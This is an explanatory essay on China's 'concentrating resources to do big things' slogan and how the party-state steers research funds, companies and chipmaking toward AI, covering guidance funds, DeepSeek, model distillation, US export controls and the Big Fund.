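# "Concentrating resources to do big things" and China's AI mobilization

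## What the slogan claims and where it comes from

"Concentrating resources to do big things" (集中力量办大事, *jizhong liliang ban dashi*) is a Chinese Communist Party slogan. Party leaders use it to argue that socialism has an advantage over capitalism because a socialist state can direct a whole country's money, people and institutions toward a chosen goal. It has been part of China's official policy on artificial intelligence since 2017.

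The seven characters literally mean something like "gather strength, do big matters." The word for strength, 力量, covers people and institutions as well as money. Official and academic translations include "concentrate our forces on a major task," "pool resources in a major mission," and "concentrate forces to do major undertakings," so an English reader can easily meet the slogan several times without realizing it is the same phrase.

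The slogan refers to the concentration of resources by the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. In AI, one of the main resources to concentrate is compute, the processing capacity developers use to train and run models. Compute is scarce in China partly because US and allied export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the country.

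### From Deng to Xi

The idea goes back at least to October 14, 1982, when Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, spoke to the heads of the State Planning Commission, which drew up the country's economic plans. The Party had just set out to quadruple industrial and agricultural output by 2000. Deng (1982), in *In the First Decade, Prepare For the Second*, told the planners to put their funds into the projects that could start soonest. If money and materials ran short, they should cut local projects, above all ordinary processing factories. He argued that socialism was superior partly because a whole people could "work as one and concentrate their strength on key projects." In the next sentence he conceded that socialism made poor use of the market and that its economy was too rigid.

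Later speakers quote the praise more often than the complaint, but Deng presented them as one problem. He said the economy would develop if planners handled the relation between plan and market properly, and that otherwise "things will go badly." He also openly acknowledged that concentrating resources on one project means others lose their funding.

Ten years later he gave the idea its now standard wording, during the tour of southern cities on which he pressed for faster market reform. In the official English translation (Deng 1994, *Selected Works of Deng Xiaoping, Volume III*), he says socialism has "the advantage of being able to concentrate our forces on a major task." This time the task was rapid growth in general, in several bursts, rather than a list of power stations and coal mines. He had just cited Japan, South Korea and parts of Southeast Asia as examples of rapid growth, which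 were odd choices for a claim about socialism.

Xi Jinping applied the slogan to science and technology. *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology* (Xi, 2016), a speech to scientists and engineers on May 30, 2016, calls the capacity to "pool resources in a major mission" the socialist system's greatest strength and "the key to our success." Xi promised a new mechanism for doing so under a market economy. But he also said officials would not interfere in basic research or press scientists for quick results, in effect admitting that the method does not suit every kind of work. In October 2019, a plenum of the Party's Central Committee listed the slogan among the notable strengths of China's system of government and called for a new national system to tackle core technologies.

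### The nuclear weapons precedent

The usual proof that the method works is the program Chinese writers call "two bombs, one satellite," which gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. China exploded an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and put a satellite in orbit in 1970. Marshal Nie Rongzhen directed the research. From late 1962, a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai ranked above the ministries and could settle their disputes over people, equipment and materials.

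Deng had this way of working in mind in 1982. He complained that skilled people were going to waste because of barriers between the military and civilian sectors, between departments and between regions. Nie "used to be in charge of these matters," Deng said, and in those days the state could transfer staff as needed and employ them in large numbers on key projects. He did not mention the bomb then, but in 1992 he went almost directly from the slogan to thanking the scientists who had built the bombs and satellites under very hard conditions.

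The goal suited the method unusually well. Four countries had tested atomic bombs before China did, so Chinese planners knew that a bomb could be built and roughly how, and Soviet advisers had helped in the early years. The planners could divide the work and assign each part to an institute. A test explosion left little doubt about success. The bomb also had only one customer, which was not very concerned about the price.

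The bomb precedent fits some parts of AI better than others. China's effort to reproduce bottleneck technologies, which foreign suppliers could cut off, resembles the bomb program in some ways. The lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, for example, already exist, so they are known to be possible. But a chip factory, unlike a bomb program, has to make millions of working products at a bearable cost. Research on new AI models resembles the bomb program even less, because no one knows beforehand which approach will succeed and planners have no finished example to copy.

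### The new whole-nation system

The new whole-nation system (新型举国体制) is the policy that is supposed to adapt the old method to a market economy. Under it, the party-state organizes government bodies, companies and universities around priority technologies while keeping markets. Its name, too, has many English versions. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) uses "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide," while Reuters' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025) uses "new whole national system."

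The main new element is the private sector. According to the editors' notes in Deng's *Selected Works*, the state had basically finished turning China's private industry and commerce into joint state-private enterprises by the end of 1956, with state representatives in charge. Nie and Zhou therefore had no independent companies to win over. The state assigned engineers to their jobs, and no rival employer could offer them more.

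Private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now do much of China's leading AI work, and they have their own customers, investors and technical opinions. Officials can and do pressure these companies, but they cannot run them as Nie ran an institute, so they have to rely more on inducements. Xinhua reported that when Xi spoke about AI to the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, in April 2025, he listed tools including tax incentives, government purchasing, intellectual property rules and finance for technology companies. In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, the researcher Kristy Loke describes the approach as a balance between strong state support and an acknowledged role for the market.

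That balance is hard to strike. The bomb program moved fast because the state could order people about, and giving companies more choice reduces that power, but it also helps remedy the rigidity that Deng complained of. Whether the new system combines the strengths of both arrangements or just some of the weaknesses of each depends on how it is carried out, which is now largely the job of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, set up in 2023.

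### The 2017 AI plan

The same tension is present in the founding document of China's AI policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), or New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in July 2017. Its final goal is for China to be the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. DigiChina published an English version, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), within two weeks.

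"Concentrating resources to do big things" appears twice in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, first under "systems layout," one of its four basic principles. That principle calls for full use of socialism's advantage in concentrating resources, and applies it to the joint planning of research projects, research bases and talent. The next principle, "market-dominant," assigns companies the main role in choosing technical routes and setting product standards, and gives the government responsibility for planning, policy support, security, regulation and ethical rules.

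The slogan appears again as a rule for managing a major national AI science project, which the State Council gave a "1+N" structure. The "1" is a new program for basic theory and technologies shared by many users. The "N" stands for AI work inside existing state programs, including those for high-end chips and chipmaking equipment. Managers are to follow the principle of concentrating resources and breaking through at key points, and the same sentence also calls for full use of market mechanisms. English readers can miss the slogan here because the DigiChina translation renders it as "focus on doing things."

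One can read the two principles as a division of labor. The state concentrates on theory, shared tools and infrastructure, where companies tend to invest too little, and leaves products to the companies. The plan's passage on funding fits this reading, since it gives public money a guiding role and the market the dominant role in allocating resources. But the plan contains no rule for when the state and companies disagree, such as when a company prefers to train its models on foreign chips but the government wants to build up a domestic supplier.

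The plan's contents also show little concentration. The State Council listed eight fields of basic theory, eight families of shared technology and five kinds of supporting platform, followed by applications from farming and logistics to courts and care for the elderly. The list includes natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, but also swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and quantum machine learning. This breadth may well have been sensible in 2017, when few people foresaw how far language models would go. Still, it differs from the bomb program, which had a handful of goals and directed everything toward them.

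### The slogan since 2024

Xi's recent speeches repeat the claim and add complaints about how the system works. In *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, delivered on June 24, 2024, Xi (2024) listed the socialist system's power to concentrate resources among the lessons of China's technological rise. The first task he set for the future was to make full use of the new whole-nation system, though he also gave the market a "decisive role" in allocating scientific resources. He wanted researchers to remove bottlenecks in areas including chips, machine tools and basic software.

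In the same address he criticized Chinese research for weak organization and "scattered and duplicated resources," in the official English version of *Striving to Build a Country Strong in Science and Technology* (Xi, 2025). The criticism is awkward for the slogan, because a state that is especially good at concentrating resources should avoid scattering them. Xi described this as a continuing problem 42 years after Deng told planners to stop starting everything at once.

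The Politburo study session of April 25, 2025 applied the new whole-nation system directly to AI. It was the Politburo's first such session on AI since 2018, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Xi called for breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, and for a base of AI hardware and software under China's own control. But as in the 2017 plan, he wanted companies to lead the wider effort to put AI to use, together with universities, research institutes and end users.

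Xi last addressed the science academies on July 8, 2026. Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) quotes him calling the 2026–2030 five-year plan period "a critical phase" for China's strength in science and technology. *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, a translation in the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, gives his six points in Chinese and English. He did not include the older slogan among them, and instead credited the new whole-nation system with giving China a good deal of experience in organized research. He named AI first among the frontier fields for major state projects.

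He had figures to support the part about gathering resources. China's spending on research and development grew by an average of 10% a year from 2021 to 2025. In 2025 it reached 2.8% of the economy, exceeding the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the first time. But he also said that some of this money was being wasted or spent on duplicate work. He warned regions against chasing the same fashionable technologies, and promised to punish corruption in grant applications and equipment purchases.

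### Three claims to test

The slogan combines three claims. Xi's complaints show why it helps to consider them separately, since evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*The party-state can gather resources quickly.* The weapons program and the recent growth in research spending both support this. For AI, the relevant evidence is in the national computing projects and the Big Fund, the central government's main vehicle for investing in chip companies. Announced sums are weak evidence. The test is how much money, equipment and skilled labor reaches the chosen task, and how soon.

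*The party-state can choose a few right targets.* The main counterexample to this assumption is the Great Leap Forward. In August 1958 the Politburo decided that China would produce 10.7 million tons of steel that year, double the output of 1957, and a mass campaign followed. Deng's *Selected Works* concedes in an editorial note that the Leap "wasted enormous human and material resources" and threw the economy out of balance, but it leaves out the famine, which killed tens of millions of people. The state succeeded in concentrating its resources, but on the wrong goal, which the same note says the leaders set under the influence of exaggerated claims and false reports.

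Concentration makes such errors more serious, because few independent efforts remain that could show a better way. The duplication Xi complains about is a different failure, in which many local governments pick the same target and each builds its own version. A fair test of the party-state's judgment has to cover both failures. It should also count the projects officials dropped, not only the successes they now celebrate.

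*The party-state does both of these things better than capitalist countries do.* American history is the obvious difficulty for this claim. The United States built an atomic bomb before China did, and in much the same way, by concentrating resources. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and produced a working weapon about three years after the army took charge of it. The Apollo program put astronauts on the Moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, and NASA's budget peaked at more than 4% of federal spending. Both programs relied heavily on private contractors.

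A defender of the slogan can answer that these were exceptions. The United States concentrated its resources during a world war and at a tense point in the Cold War, and cut the space budget once the pressure eased, whereas the party-state can pursue a goal in ordinary times and across several five-year plans. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves a much narrower claim about persistence, which is useful only if the goal was well chosen.

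Some Chinese scholars argue that the United States has an "implicit" national system, with which China's can be openly compared. They have a point, since American defense contracts and research grants have long supported computing and chipmaking without a slogan. But in making this argument, they give up the part of the claim that Deng cared about. If Washington can do it too, then concentrating resources is something capable states do, whether or not they are socialist, and the remaining question is whether China gets more for its money.

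## How the state steers research, money and companies toward AI

Whether China gets more for its money depends a good deal on how its leaders' priorities reach the people who do the work. In AI, a priority passes from a Party commission to the ministries, then to investment funds, banks and research teams, and finally to local governments and companies.

### From the Party leadership to the laboratory

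The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in March 2023, is at the top of this chain. It deliberates on national strategy, decides on major research projects and coordinates the national laboratories. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes the commission as a return to the centralized, Party-led arrangement of the Cold War, but over a much larger and more commercial research system.

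The Commission is secretive. Only in June 2024 did it become publicly known that its director is Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee and former chief of staff to Xi. The science minister, whose ministry serves as the Commission's permanent office, has said that the Commission approved several major national projects, but Cheung could find a public announcement of only one, on deep-earth and mineral resources.

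Ministries write the priorities into plans. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. It also names ten new industries to cultivate, including humanoid robots and other AI that acts in the physical world.

The money increasingly comes from investors and lenders. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the US research organization RAND, describes an "investor state" that has grown as direct subsidies declined. Its main vehicle is the government guidance fund. A government provides seed capital and sets the priorities, professional managers pick the investments, and outside investors, often state banks or state-owned companies, add capital. The number of these funds, of which the Big Fund is the best known, grew from fewer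 than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 in 2024.

Technology strategy only partly explains that growth. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) traces it to a reform of the Budget Law. Local officials also found that they could spend more freely through funds than through ordinary budgets.

State banks lend to favored industries too, and in 2024 the central bank set up a 500 billion yuan facility to refinance loans for innovation and new equipment. But bank loans suit factory expansion better than uncertain research, because the bank may lose its money if the research fails and collects only interest if it succeeds.

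Officials recruit some research teams through open challenges, known in Chinese as "unveiling the list" (揭榜挂帅). A ministry publishes a list of technical problems, often bottleneck technologies. Qualified teams choose a problem, sign a commitment to solve it by a deadline, and then receive flexible funding. A round that the industry ministry opened in August 2023 included general-purpose AI and humanoid robots. Open challenges let the state choose a problem without choosing the team in advance, which is an improvement on assigning the work to one institute. But officials still have to specify the problem, so they can't use this method to seek breakthroughs that nobody has thought of.

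Larger tasks go to innovation consortia. The central government has about two dozen, on subjects such as industrial software and computing networks. Central state-owned companies lead them, with universities and private companies as members. This arrangement is odd for AI because the private companies usually know more about it than the state-owned ones.

### What companies gain and what they owe

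The state favors companies that fit its plan. By late 2024 the industry ministry had named about 14,600 specialized small companies "Little Giants," a status that brings easier credit, tax breaks and priority in government purchasing. Under rules from September 2025, Chinese-made goods also receive a 20% price advantage in government tenders.

In return, companies accept political supervision. About half of private companies had a Party unit by 2018. State entities hold "golden shares" of 1–2% in ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other platforms. These shares can carry a board seat and veto rights. Regulators can also punish companies that displease them. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan for anticompetitive conduct, during a wider crackdown on internet companies that began after the company's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators.

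The government also asks companies and public buyers to adopt domestic technology that may be worse or more expensive. DiPippo and colleagues point out that this moves part of the cost of industrial policy off the public budget. Official spending figures therefore understate what the country pays. These requests also give companies a reason to describe their work as whatever the latest plan favors.

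### Are resources concentrated at all?

In *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, Groenewegen-Lau (2024) found no public shortlist of top priorities. The government never published its long-term science plan for 2021–2035, and Chinese commentators rarely discussed how many technologies the country had the resources to concentrate on. He cites Barry Naughton, Siwen Xiao and Yaosheng Xu, who counted around 50 priority technologies, many of them very broad. He considers this too many to amount to concentration.

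Groenewegen-Lau reports that research funding, investment, publications and patents showed no clear priorities. The shortlist might be secret, as the bomb program was, but a secret list that moved a large share of the country's resources should leave traces in these data.

His brief appeared less than a year after the Commission's creation, and central control has tightened since. By mid-2024 more than ten provinces had their own commissions, many headed jointly by the provincial Party secretary and the governor. Cheung sees these bodies and the consortia as signs that the system is becoming much better at mobilizing resources.

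In the more reserved RAND study, DiPippo and colleagues find that coordination is strongest when leaders set the agenda and weaker when others have to carry it out. Local planning and industry departments still answer mainly to local governments, whose officials win promotion largely through economic growth. In July 2025 Xi complained about repeated proposals for projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, asking, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" The State Council had already told provinces in January 2025 to consolidate their funds and avoid duplication. In January 2026 ministries added lists of permitted and prohibited investments, with annual evaluations. It is too early to know whether these rules work.

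Investment data from before these reforms also show little concentration. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, tracked investments by 1,863 government funds, with $912 billion in total capital, up to the second quarter of 2023. AI companies received 23% of the money these funds invested and 21% of the money private venture capital invested. The two groups also shared four of their five largest sectors. If the state had been concentrating its money on AI, one would expect its investments to differ more from those of private venture capital.

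The government funds also spread their money more widely across the country than private investors did, and were overrepresented in poorer regions relative to the number of AI companies there. This is close to the opposite of concentrating resources, though it may be good regional policy. China has so far centralized authority more than money, which remains fairly dispersed.

### What the money has bought

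Dispersed money can still be well spent, as some results from the study by Beraja and colleagues suggest. Because government funds often invest through other funds, the economists traced ownership through up to four layers to find the companies that ultimately received the money. AI companies that received government money had produced less software beforehand than those with private backing, but their software output grew faster afterward.

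Private investors also seemed to respond to government investment. Of the AI companies with both government and private funding, 71% received the government money first, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the study. Private money was more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company itself than when the government money had come through an intermediary.

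One explanation is that officials are good at spotting promising companies that private investors overlook. Another is that investors value the political protection that a government stake implies, whatever they think of the technology. Growth is also easier from a low base, and a count of software products is weak evidence of their quality. According to the Stanford summary, it is unclear whether the results justify the size of the investment.

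The evidence on government contracts is stronger but narrower. Government agencies buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year, and a contract can bring data as well as revenue. In an earlier study of facial recognition companies, Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared police contracts that gave access to a lot of surveillance video with those that gave less. Companies with the data-rich contracts went on to develop more software for both commercial and government use. But facial recognition is an unusually favorable case, because the police had both the data and a use for the product. Surveillance video is much less useful to a company building a chatbot.

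Studies of the whole economy are less favorable to state support. *Picking Winners?* (2022), by Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren, used the accounts of listed Chinese companies from 2007 to 2018 to study subsidies. Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, and the recipients' productivity did not improve afterward, though employment rose. Officials may have been protecting jobs, a reasonable goal but a different one from technological leadership.

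In 2025, International Monetary Fund economists Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao estimated that China's industrial policy cost roughly 4% of GDP in 2023, counting cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land. They also estimated that it had lowered productivity by about 1.2%, and GDP by up to 2%, by drawing labor and capital into less productive uses.

DiPippo and colleagues warn that the 4% figure may be too high, because the IMF economists assumed that unlisted companies receive support at the same rate as listed ones. An earlier, narrower estimate, which DiPippo also worked on, put Chinese spending at no less than 1.7% of GDP in 2019, more than four times the American share. None of these figures covers AI separately, and AI may have fared better or worse than industries such as shipbuilding and steel.

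Another problem with the funds is that much of the announced money never arrives. Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, examined 1,849 funds and found that only 26% had reached their target size by 2021. Only about a third had made an investment. Commitments across all guidance funds had passed 13 trillion yuan by 2025, but only roughly half of that was invested.

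Start-ups that do get funding can face pressure to return it quickly. More than half of local funds have used contracts that require a start-up to buy back the fund's shares if it misses a revenue or stock-listing target, which makes the investment a disguised loan. The funds typically run for six or seven years, while many companies developing difficult hardware need 12 to 15.

### Catching up and inventing

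Many China specialists think mobilization works better for catching up than for inventing. In a joint brief from IGCC, a University of California institute, and MERICS, a German think tank, Groenewegen-Lau expects the new whole-nation system to work best where China can emulate an established technology, as it did with atomic bombs, navigation satellites and high-speed rail. He gives private entrepreneurs much more of the credit for solar panels, electric vehicles and digital platforms.

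The planners of the bomb program had a finished example to work toward. At the frontier, where no such example exists, the usual way to find the right approach is to let many teams try different ones, most of which fail. Officials whose careers depend on visible results have little reason to fund projects that will probably fail.

Cheung points out, however, that China's weapons scientists under Mao had to do a good deal of original work because they had little access to foreign know-how. He also thinks China is beginning to catch up with the United States in quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and nuclear fusion, fields where there is less to copy. Still, he expects a world-class system for original innovation to take at least another one to two decades.

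DiPippo and colleagues think the state contributed somewhat later in the process, by speeding up production and adoption once a technology was commercially viable, especially in batteries, solar panels and electric vehicles. Duplicate investment and price wars were expensive, but they came from the same competition that made Chinese companies fast and cheap. DiPippo and colleagues worry that Beijing's remedy for the waste could damage that competition.

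Groenewegen-Lau wrote in February 2024 that the key test of the new whole-nation system would be whether it could spur innovation by technology entrepreneurs. He thought it looked unlikely to do so.

### DeepSeek

Less than a year later, on January 20, 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it.

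DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed this work through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, and not with state money. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale in 2022. Officials had noticed DeepSeek by the time R1 came out, since Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang the same day. The state embraced the company publicly afterward. Xi met Liang and other entrepreneurs on February 17, and local governments and state-owned companies rushed to install DeepSeek's models.

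Chinese entrepreneurs soon did innovate, but this doesn't contradict Groenewegen-Lau. He doubted whether the new whole-nation system would be what spurred them, and the example of DeepSeek supports that doubt.

The state did help DeepSeek indirectly. Most of the company's researchers studied at Chinese universities, where enrollment had grown more than fivefold after the government began expanding it in 1999. That expansion was one of the most useful things the party-state did for AI, although it wasn't designed for that purpose. Some other Chinese developers have more direct ties to the state. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, grew out of Tsinghua University, a public institution, and has taken money from investment funds backed by several city governments.

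DeepSeek also complicates the argument that mobilization works best for catching up with a known target. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1, so DeepSeek knew what it was aiming for, and as a private laboratory it got there before any state consortium. When the target moves every few months, a consortium may be too slow even if the work is mostly imitation. R1 was also more than imitation, since DeepSeek published training methods that laboratories elsewhere adopted.

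State approval also came with demands on companies. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The company ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. The 2017 AI plan had no rule for this kind of disagreement between officials and a company.

### Why the gap with US models narrowed

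American officials point to distillation as a less flattering explanation for China's progress. Developers distill a model by training a "student" on the outputs of a stronger "teacher." The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, covers more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The reporters found that this practice, known as distillation, had since spread from academic experiments into ordinary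 industrial use.

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because China's progress would look less impressive and easier to stop if it were mostly copied.

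The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much of China's progress it explains. The Shanghai researchers, for example, were improving a large model that Alibaba had already built. Distillation can transfer selected skills cheaply, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for compute. Developers in Europe and India can also query American models, but few have come as close to matching them, so something else about China must matter too.

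The most likely candidates are skilled engineers and intense competition among private companies with money to spend. Alibaba, DeepSeek and their rivals release models that developers can download and compare, so a weak one loses users quickly. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models, which they would have little reason to do if the models were just poor copies.

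No study has separated these causes, so any ranking is a judgment. Talent and private competition seem to matter most, with distillation as a substantial shortcut. Direct state support explains less, at least for the models themselves, though public universities produced much of the talent.

The state may matter more for what happens next. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in factories, though they do not tell companies to distill American models, according to the AsiaOne report. Small, cheap models would work well for this even if they were never the world's best. The Shanghai researchers, who used distillation themselves, warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers who want to lead dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

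## What state funding has delivered in chipmaking

A developer can learn a lot from a rival's AI model by sending it questions, but nobody can copy a chip factory that way. Each silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps, on machines that only a handful of companies can build, and a small error at any step can ruin a chip.

This makes chipmaking the hardest test of the slogan, but a fair one, because foreign companies have shown that the goal is possible and Chinese leaders have treated it as urgent for more than a decade. Yet *Semiconductors*, a set of essays for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, notes that of the ten priority sectors in Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial program, the government missed its targets only in chips (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang 2025).

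### The supply chain

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Most of the best comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens. Huawei and others use it to design capable AI chips, so design is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry, but it is still exposed to US export controls. Washington restricted EDA sales to China in May 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July, when Beijing agreed to speed up shipments of rare earths.

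The next step, printing the circuits onto the wafer by lithography, is China's worst bottleneck. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories rely on older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and ASML has 98.7% of that market too, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A DUV machine can print chips of the 28-nanometer generation in a single exposure. Factories can reach the 7-nanometer generation by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of a defect.

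SMIC, a partly state-owned company, makes most of China's advanced chips. It is at least two generations behind TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Lithography holds SMIC back more than other equipment does, since Chinese companies already sell plenty of machines for etching wafers and depositing thin films on them.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Export controls have cut Chinese chipmakers off from these three companies' latest products, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

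The last step, packaging, joins the processor and memory in one unit. China is strong at this step. Its largest packaging company, JCET, ranked third in the world by revenue in 2023, according to Caixin's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025), but TSMC leads in the difficult packaging that AI chips require.

The scarcest link in the supply chain limits total output. A surplus of packaging plants cannot make up for a shortage of memory chips, so the state can spend a great deal on chipmaking and get few additional AI processors.

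### What the export controls block

The United States introduced broad export controls in October 2022, covering the fastest AI chips and the equipment for making advanced ones. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted equipment too. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just below the limits, so the United States lowered the limits in 2023. It added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024.

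Since then the policy has alternately loosened and tightened. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January. It also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allowed them again in July in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 it began considering sales of the much more powerful H200 case by case, and later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

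By then Beijing had become an obstacle as well. Each company's American license covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why.

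Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to close this route. Suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), works out to roughly 760 H200s, which is tiny for AI training. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

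### How the Big Fund works

Like other guidance funds, the Big Fund buys shares in companies rather than giving them grants. Its money comes from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies. It can sell a successful stake and invest the proceeds elsewhere, and banks and local governments take its backing as a sign that a company has official support.

| Phase | Set up | Capital | Main aims |
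|---|---|---|---|
| I | September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chip factories, with smaller sums for design and packaging |
| II | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan | More factories, plus domestic equipment and materials |
| III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Equipment, materials, and processors and memory for AI |

State funding is now aimed closer to the bottlenecks in chipmaking. New factories were the quickest thing to fund, but filling them with foreign machines does little to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

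China originally aimed to make 40% of the chips it needed by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026). In a 2025 essay for Caixin, Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association put the share at half, up from 13.5% in 2013. That is a large increase, but even by an industry insider's estimate, China missed the 70% target by a wide margin. The figure counts simple chips for household appliances as well as AI processors, so it is a poor measure of how China is doing at the frontier.

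The Big Fund remains central to the industry. In June 2026 SMIC issued new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to buy the 49% of a Beijing subsidiary it did not already own. The fund was one of the sellers and became SMIC's third-largest shareholder, according to *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026). It had helped to pay for a factory and now holds shares in the listed parent company, which are easier to sell. The deal changed who owned the factory but did not itself add any machines.

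### Yield

Money can build a production line without making it efficient. The usual measure of efficiency is yield, the share of the chips on a wafer that work:

usable chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

Suppose a line processes 1,000 wafers at $10,000 each, each wafer holds 60 large AI chips, and a working chip sells for $500. At a yield of 20%, the line makes 12,000 usable chips, which bring in $6 million against costs of $10 million. A $4 million subsidy keeps the line open, but each usable chip still costs $833 to make. At a yield of 60%, the same line would make 36,000 chips at $278 each and earn a profit of $8 million without a subsidy.

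The inefficient line could also produce 36,000 chips by processing three times as many wafers. But it would need about three times the machine capacity, and the export controls make the most important machines hard to get.

The subsidy may still be worthwhile, because engineers raise yield mainly by running the line, finding defects and adjusting the process. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year, and that production had become profitable for the first time.

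However, a chipmaker can make a profit without being efficient if its customers have few alternatives. In 2026 Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT, one of its main AI chips, by 60%, citing a shortage of components. In the example, a 60% price rise would cut the loss at a 20% yield from $4 million to $400,000. The yield would be the same, but customers would be paying $3.6 million of the $4 million that the state had paid before.

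### Corruption and an abandoned factory

In July 2022 Party investigators announced cases against Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's president, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that managed its investments. The authorities also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that had received money from the fund and defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

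Time reported in September 2022 that senior officials were angry about theft and about the lack of a breakthrough comparable to those of earlier national programs, after the state had put tens of billions of dollars into chips over a decade. Yet less than two years later, the government set up the largest phase of the fund so far, which suggests that it blamed the fund's managers more than the practice of funding chips through the state.

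The best-known failed factory is Wuhan Hongxin, whose founders had no real experience in chipmaking. They started the company in 2017 with a plan to invest 128 billion yuan and make 14-nanometer chips, then 7-nanometer chips. They won the support of a district government in Wuhan and hired a former head of research at TSMC. They also obtained an ASML lithography machine, but soon pledged it to a bank as security for a loan. The money ran out in 2020 and the district government took over. The company dismissed its staff in 2021 without ever starting commercial production.

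Local officials, not the Big Fund, backed this project. They lacked the expertise to judge the founders' promises and had little reason to ask whether China needed another chip factory in their district. Central decision-making might have prevented the mistake, which is an argument for concentrating resources. But the corruption cases show that giving a few people control of the money also carries risks.

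### What China can make now

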